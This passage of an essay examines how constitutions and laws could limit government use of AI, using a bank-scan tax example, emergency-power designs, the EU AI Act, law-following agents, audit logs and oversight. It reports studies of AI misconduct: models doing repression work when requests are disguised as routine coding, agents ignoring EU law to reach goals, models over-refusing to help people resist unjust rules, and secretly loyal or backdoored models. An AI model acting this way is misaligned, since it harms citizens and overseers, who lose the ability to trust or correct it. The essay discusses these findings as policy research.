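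AI companies are in a much better position because they are large, rich organisations that defend their own interests, as Anthropic did in court. So if a country adopted a right to privacy and a right to compute on the same day, the right to compute would probably hold up better. People who want to limit the state might end up making companies hard to regulate without protecting citizens from surveillance.

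AI could also help or harm the organisations that defend rights. A small charity could use it to search thousands of official documents or help every member file a complaint. But surveillance software is good at finding the people who hold a group together, and Chinese counties that got extra cameras arrested more activists. Limits on watching political groups may therefore also protect the other rights those groups defend.

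### Emergencies

Governments are most likely to seek new powers over AI after a disaster. About nine in ten constitutions have special rules for emergencies. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt studied what difference these rules made after natural disasters in many countries. Where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency, more people died in disasters of similar severity. Where declaring an emergency was easier, basic rights suffered more.

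The researchers hadn't expected the extra deaths. They think the most plausible explanation is that some governments use a disaster as a pretext for gaining power instead of concentrating on the rescue. Badly governed countries might also be more likely to write such clauses, which would make the clauses look worse than they are. Even so, the study counts against the idea that loosening the limits on executives is enough to save lives.

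Stephen Holmes argues that giving a government more discretion in an emergency might not help. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, he wrote in a 2009 article that people who deal with emergencies for a living rely on rules. Doctors and nurses in intensive care, for example, follow strict protocols because panic leads to mistakes. He also thinks that a government that doesn't have to give reasons "may soon have no plausible reasons for its actions". The comparison with intensive care fits familiar dangers best, because hospitals write their protocols after seeing thousands of similar patients. There is no comparable experience with AI disasters, so the first rules for them may be wrong.

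In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to allow emergency powers without letting them become permanent. After a terrorist attack, a president could act alone for only a week or two. The emergency would then end unless both houses of Congress voted to continue it, and each renewal would require a larger majority.

| Vote in Congress | Share needed to continue | Senators who could end the emergency |
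|---|---|---|
| First | A simple majority | 51 |
| Two months later | 60% | 41 |
| Four months later | 70% | 31 |
| Six months later, then every two months | 80% | 21 |

Under the National Emergencies Act, by contrast, the president can renew an emergency alone, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to end one over a veto. Ackerman also wanted the opposition party to hold a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that the people with the most reason to look for abuses could investigate them.

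His plan builds on the ordinary sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date. Repealing a law takes effort, so laws already in force tend to stay. With a sunset clause, this inertia works in favor of those who want less state power, because officials have to explain why they still need the law while its opponents only have to wait. But a legislature can renew laws out of habit, or attach the renewal to a bill that nobody dares to vote down. The plan's rising majorities make habitual renewal less likely, because at 80% the opposition has to agree.

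They also give small groups a lot of power. Twenty-one senators could end an emergency that was still needed, or threaten to end it unless they got an unrelated concession. Even a law with an ordinary expiry date can lapse because of an unrelated dispute, as Section 702 did in June 2026.

Ackerman's plan might not suit AI emergencies, which can be as short as the attack on Hugging Face. Unless the law counted them together, a president could avoid the 60% vote by issuing a series of brief orders like the one that took Anthropic's models offline. Ackerman's plan also makes an emergency easy to start, which is the feature that Bjørnskov and Voigt associate with damage to rights. A clear definition of an AI emergency would help, but it would be hard to write for dangers nobody has seen yet.

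### Guarding against the worst

Many arguments for strict limits rest on the idea that a constitution should be designed for the worst ruler imaginable. Buchanan reasoned this way about taxes. Adrian Vermeule calls this approach precautionary constitutionalism and criticises it in *The Constitution of Risk* (2014). He compares it to a drug agency that considers only the harm a new drug might do, and so keeps it off the market while patients die without it. A constitution that guards only against abuse of power can likewise increase other risks, including some that the government exists to prevent. Vermeule prefers to weigh all the risks together, which he calls optimising.

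The American founders argued over this question when they debated whether to allow a permanent army. Opponents of the new constitution feared that such an army would let a president seize power, and some wanted to ban one in peacetime. Alexander Hamilton replied in *Federalist* 25 that, under a ban, the country would have to wait for an invasion before it could prepare for one. He added that a government will break a rule that necessity makes impossible to follow, and that breaking one rule makes it easier to break others. Pennsylvania's constitution opposed keeping an army in peacetime, but the state had raised troops anyway when it faced disorder.

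Vermeule's criticism applies to both sides of the debate about AI. Someone who wants to deny the state any power over AI developers, in case a tyrant inherits it, also has to weigh the cyberattacks and engineered diseases that the power might have prevented. Bostrom's freedom tag is a precaution against a few people destroying the world, but it would also give a future dictator nearly everything he could want.

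Suppose that a power to block the release of dangerous models would cut the chance of a catastrophe over the next twenty years from 3% to 2% but raise the chance of tyranny from 1% to 1.5%. If the two are equally bad, the power is worth having. If tyranny is three times as bad, it isn't, because the added risk of tyranny then outweighs the reduced risk of catastrophe. But requiring a judge's approval might cut the added risk of tyranny to 0.1 percentage points while giving up only 0.2 points of protection against catastrophe. The power would then be worth having in either case.

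Nobody knows how large the risks really are, and officials who want a power will tend to produce estimates that favour it. This is the best argument for precaution, since a flat prohibition is harder to argue away than an estimate. Irreversibility doesn't settle which risk to guard against. Some people would say tyranny deserves special caution because a tyrant can stop anyone from correcting the mistake, but deaths can't be undone either.

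People who want strict limits may find Hamilton's warning the most useful part of the argument. The government would probably break a complete ban on using AI to search for terrorists' messages, or repeal it in a panic, after the first large attack that such a search might have stopped. Whatever replaced the ban might have no limits at all. Officials would have less reason to break a rule that allowed such searches with a warrant.

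## Which limits would suit a government that uses AI

If officials are likely to break a complete ban in the first emergency, the alternative is to let the government use AI under conditions. Researchers and legislators have proposed many, and applying them all to the same case shows more clearly what each one does.

Suppose a tax agency in a country of 150 million taxpayers wants AI to scan every bank account for undeclared income. It has good reason to, since the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates that Americans misreport about 1% of their wages, which employers report to it, but 55% of the income that nobody else reports to it. If 2% of taxpayers cheat, and the software flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else, the agency gets a list of 2.7 million cheats and about 1.5 million honest people. A list of suspected terrorists would be much less accurate, because terrorism is far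 rarer than tax evasion. But bank records also show who pays a psychiatrist, a divorce lawyer or an opposition party.

The Biden administration proposed a much milder measure in 2021. Banks would have reported the total money going in and out of most accounts each year, but not individual payments. Banks and voters objected, and Congress dropped the idea.

### Rules on data

Once an agency has collected a lot of data for one purpose, someone may use it for another. Moscow's metro introduced face recognition for paying fares. By 2022 police had used the system to detain 141 residents over protests, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026). In the United States, the IRS gave immigration officers about 47,000 people's addresses from tax records in August 2025, and a federal judge put the arrangement on hold that November.

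A warrant rule doesn't fit the bank scan, because the scan looks at everyone to find the evidence that a warrant requires. American tax law has a closer model. If the IRS wants a bank's records on customers it can't name, it must first persuade a judge that there is a reasonable basis for thinking they have broken the tax laws. No judge could find that about all 150 million taxpayers, so a legislature that wanted the scan would have to authorise it specifically. The legislature could limit the software to reporting gaps between people's deposits and their declared income, and require a warrant before an official read individual payments or searched the accounts for anything else.

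Officials could get round this by buying similar information from budgeting apps, so the law would also have to ban that. It would also have to require the bank data to be kept in a separate database, because an immigration officer who can log in to a shared one could see the data without asking anybody.

The Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would put similar limits on federal agencies, is still before Congress. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Its warrant rule would not protect the foreigners whom Section 702 targets.

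Agencies can get around rules on searches by looking at information in ways that don't count as a search, as the FBI seems to have done with its filtering tools. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the FBI gave up one tool after the Justice Department noticed, then reportedly built another that did the same thing. A better rule would depend on what officials learn about a person, however they learn it.

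These rules would barely hinder the tax agency, because it doesn't need medical or immigration records to find undeclared income. They would hinder a welfare office more when it looks for people who claim benefits under two names, because that fraud may only show up when officials join databases.

### What European law already requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has barred police since February 2025 from using face recognition on live cameras in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to look for missing people or particular victims of crimes such as kidnapping. They may use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

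Even then, the country must have passed its own law allowing the practice, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. If they are refused, they must stop and delete the results.

The act has looser rules for searching recorded footage for a suspect. These rules are in its part on "high-risk" systems, which was due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that part to as late as December 2027.

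The act's biggest gap is that it doesn't cover systems governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues think this leaves the area open to challenge and interpretation. A government that wanted to watch a protest movement could give the job to its security service.

The act would hardly apply to the bank scan either. According to its preamble, AI that tax authorities use in administrative proceedings doesn't count as high-risk law enforcement. The scan would still have to comply with European data protection law. The AI Act's rules for live face recognition, with their short list of purposes, outside approval and deletion, would also be a good basis for a law on scanning bank accounts.

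### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

Rules on data work only if somebody refuses to break them. If a minister told tax officials to freeze the accounts of opposition donors, some would refuse, partly because they could go to prison, but software can't be imprisoned. In *Law-Following AI*, O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) use the term "AI henchman" for an AI agent that will break the law for its boss unless the boss is likely to get into trouble. They want the law to require AI agents in sensitive government jobs to refuse illegal orders.

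Replacing an official with software can also leave victims with nobody to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny medicine to a prisoner who was rude to a guard, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay. But if an AI agent runs the prison and does the same, he can't sue it, because it isn't legally a person. He can't sue the medical staff either, because the agent deceived them, and in some states he can't sue the state.

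Earlier attempts to make computers follow the law mostly relied on translating laws into code, which worked badly when programmers tried it with speed limits. O'Keefe and colleagues think this translation is no longer necessary because AI models can read the laws themselves, look up cases and consult a lawyer about hard ones. They suggest that governments test AI agents before giving them sensitive work. Courts could cancel decisions made by agents that weren't built to follow the law, and Congress could let people harmed by such agents sue the federal government.

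Some of today's models would fail such a test. In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models on 138 scenarios inspired by the methods of past authoritarians. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every request that Hall made openly, while Grok 4 went along with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. But when Hall disguised the requests as routine programming jobs, in software obviously meant for repression, all five models did almost everything he asked. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning its purpose.

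Newer models have replaced all five, but the weakness is worrying because people build government software in small pieces. An agent asked only to add a column for the type of payee may be unable to tell whether officials will use the column to find tax cheats or dissidents.

Other tests give mixed results. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models for help taking power from others. The models refused about 14% of requests when one person would lose power and 41% when a whole society would. The requests didn't mention illegal methods and many could have had lawful answers, so these rates are less alarming than they sound. Results on EU law were worse. In tests reported by Euronews' *AI agents actively ignore EU law to achieve goals, study finds* (2026), the best model followed the law in 54% of scenarios and the worst in 7%. In a follow-up, *Frontier agents don’t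 comply with standards, even when instructed to*, the best reached 70%. But in *Evaluating Contextual Illegality*, a study of corporate law, the best models consistently refused unlawful requests and carried out lawful ones.

Models can also defer too much to rules. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and the models refused about 75% of the time. If a taxpayer asked such a model how to resist a debt like the ones in Robodebt, it might refuse to help.

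### Whose reading of the law

Even a perfectly obedient agent needs to know whose interpretation of the law to follow. Suppose a statute allows the bank scan "for tax purposes", and the president's lawyers write an opinion saying that donations to protest groups are a sign of tax fraud. Should the agent search for donors?

If the agent accepts the opinion that an order is legal, its refusals will never protect anyone from the president, because the person who gives the order also decides whether it is legal. But American presidents have authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could make agents ignore those interpretations. If the agent relies on its own judgment instead, it might reach a bizarre conclusion, and so might every copy of it.

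O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, though they see problems with that too. Many rules that bind the executive never come before a judge. The agent would also have to ignore some ways of winning a case, such as hiding evidence or getting a pardon. And a single judge could change every government agent's behavior overnight, which would put a lot of pressure on judges.

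I think the agent should refuse orders that courts would clearly reject and pass doubtful ones to a human official. If the official approves the search for donors, the agency will have a record of who approved it and can be prosecuted if it was a crime. This restores some of the fear of punishment that software removes, but only if a president can't pardon or easily replace the official. After a ruling by a single judge, the law could require agents to stop the disputed activity at once but wait for an appeal court before starting anything new.

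The larger problem is that the law may allow too much. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI does them at great speed or scale. An AI agent could look through 150 million accounts without breaking any rule. Requiring AI to follow the law therefore works as a limit only if legislators first rewrite the law, as in the rules on data above.

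Law-following AI would hinder a well-run agency very little, though it would occasionally refuse a lawful order. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer it to keeping AI out of government, because a government without AI would lose a lot of efficiency, fall behind its rivals and struggle to supervise private AI systems.

### Several people's approval

Developers can fail to make an agent refuse, or secretly train it not to. In their paper on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want people to check one another as well. They recommend that no one person should be able to direct enough military AI to seize power, and that armed forces should buy from several suppliers. They also want outsiders to look for secret loyalties by examining models, their training data and the code used to train them.

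An equivalent rule at the tax agency would require several signatures for any change to what the scan looks for. One could come from the head of the agency, another from a career official whom the head can't dismiss, and a third from someone the opposition chooses. The agency's software would have no setting that lets one person, even the president, override the others.

A president could defeat this limit by choosing the people who sign. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the body that had judged the NSA's phone records programme unlawful, and left it with one member. Approval can also become a formality. The Israeli army said analysts checked the targets suggested by Lavender, an AI system it used in Gaza. But Sania and colleagues cite investigative reports that the analysts spent 20 seconds on each, mostly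 to confirm that the target was male.

Tax officials would be under the same pressure. In the example, the bank scan flagged about 4.2 million people. A dozen staff could get through the list in a year if they spent 20 seconds on each person, but their approval would mean almost nothing. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 350 staff, which a large tax agency could afford. Signatures suit decisions that can wait a week, but an officer with four minutes to respond to a missile has no time to collect them. For fast decisions, several people would have to approve the rules in advance.

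### Logs that nobody can quietly change

Signatures don't help if an official later deletes the record of what the software did. A log is tamper-evident if nobody can change it without leaving a trace. In one common design, each entry carries a short code that the computer calculates from the entry and the previous code. If someone alters the record of a search from March, its code no longer matches, and neither does any later code. If the agency sends the newest code, which reveals nothing about taxpayers, to a court and a legislative committee every night, both bodies can later check whether anyone has changed earlier entries.

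Tamper-evident logs can still be useless if their entries are vague. American police who search Flock's records of number plates have to enter a reason, but according to Sania and colleagues, many entries are too vague for auditors to tell whether the search was proper. Proving that nobody has changed an entry such as "investigation" doesn't help the auditors. To make the bank scan's log useful, the software could reject any search without a case number, and auditors could compare a sample of the searches with the case files.

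Officials can also copy the data to a system that doesn't keep a log. Barez and colleagues want researchers to develop logs that prove mathematically that each of the software's decisions followed the rules, without revealing the underlying data. They admit that the methods are still brittle. These proofs can't cover a copy that nobody knows about, so inspectors would still need the right to visit the agency and look for one.

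The log would be cheap to store. Its main drawback is that staff who know a judge may read it might avoid proper searches as well as improper ones, as some FBI agents seem to have done. The log would also list everyone the agency had looked into, so courts and legislators would need to guard it carefully.

### Collecting less and explaining more

The data is much safer if the tax agency never gets it. Barez and colleagues want more research on techniques that protect privacy even if officials have bad intentions. How much these techniques would help depends on the way the agency designs the scan.

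| Design | What the agency receives | What it learns about an honest taxpayer |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of every account | Every payment | Nearly everything |
| Annual totals, as in the 2021 proposal | Two figures for each account | Roughly how much money they handle |
| A check at the bank | The names of people whose deposits are far above their declared income | Nothing, unless the check flags them by mistake |
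| Differentially private statistics | Estimates of evasion by region or trade | Almost nothing |

Differential privacy adds random noise to an answer so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's records went into it. It would help the agency decide which trades to inspect, but it can't produce a list of cheats, because it is designed to hide individuals. The noise also makes models less accurate.

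The third design looks like the best compromise. Banks don't know what their customers have declared, and the tax agency shouldn't tell them. But cryptographic methods let two parties compare figures without revealing them to each other, and these methods are practical for a calculation this simple. The agency would miss people who hide income in ways that only show up in individual payments, such as a landlord whose rent arrives in small amounts at several banks. It would have to catch them with ordinary inspections or a warrant.

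A legislature can remove the protection by ordering banks to hand over the full records, but it would have to do so openly, which is better than a change of settings inside the agency.

Requiring explanations addresses a different danger, which is that nobody can find out why the software flagged someone. Barez and colleagues list cases in democracies where oversight failed for this reason. For example, Dutch authorities used a secret model called SyRI to score people's risk of welfare fraud, and the US Transportation Security Administration secretly scored air travellers. They are right that oversight came late, but a court in The Hague did stop SyRI in 2020, partly because outsiders couldn't check how it worked.

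Amsterdam did better with its welfare fraud model, SlimmeCheck. Sania and colleagues report that the city tested the model and found it was more likely to wrongly flag people who weren't Dutch citizens. The city dropped it after a series of audits, making it the only one of the six systems that officials formally dismantled. Because the city had built the model in-house and brought in outside evaluators, it knew a lot about what was wrong.

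Barez and colleagues hope for explanations that come with guarantees, such as a proof that someone's nationality can't change their score by more than a set amount. These don't yet work for large models, and an agency acting in bad faith could publish only the flattering parts. Using a simple rule avoids these problems. If the software compares deposits with declared income, the letter to the taxpayer can show both figures, and she can explain that the extra money was a loan from her mother. The agency would catch fewer cheats than with a complicated model, but the people it accused could respond to the evidence against them.

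Barez and colleagues also want to give citizens tools to resist surveillance, such as software that scrambles faces in photographs. Such tools make sense for protesters in a dictatorship but not for bank accounts, where the people most eager to hide would mostly be tax evaders. The US already makes it a crime to split up cash deposits to keep a bank from reporting them.

### AI for the people who check

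All of these limits need someone outside the agency to enforce them, and that job gets much harder as the agency speeds up. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the FBI ran 3.4 million searches on Americans in 2021. An agency staffed by AI agents could run that many in a morning, but checking them all at five minutes each would take about 140 people a year.

Courts, legislators and watchdogs could use AI to keep up with agencies that use it. A watchdog's model could read the tax agency's whole log each night and pick out the hundred searches that look least like tax work. It could also run thousands of invented taxpayers, identical except for their surnames, through the agency's scanning software to see whether it treats them differently. A judge could use a model to check the agency's claim that a narrower search wouldn't work. Davidson and colleagues recommend building technical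 skill in the legislature as well as the executive, because legislators who depend on the agency's experts will hear only what those experts choose to tell them.

An agency could defeat its overseers by delaying access or appealing to secrecy. It could also flood them with records, though AI makes that less effective than it used to be. If the overseers and the agency buy the same model, any blind spot or secret loyalty in it would affect both, so the overseers should use a different supplier.

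Legislators can also weaken oversight themselves. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 to save money, though the office cost only a little over $20 million a year. Replacing it wouldn't reduce the tax agency's capacity, and good overseers might increase that capacity by catching mistakes before they affected a million people. But more people and more software would see the tax records, so the new office would need to log its access too.
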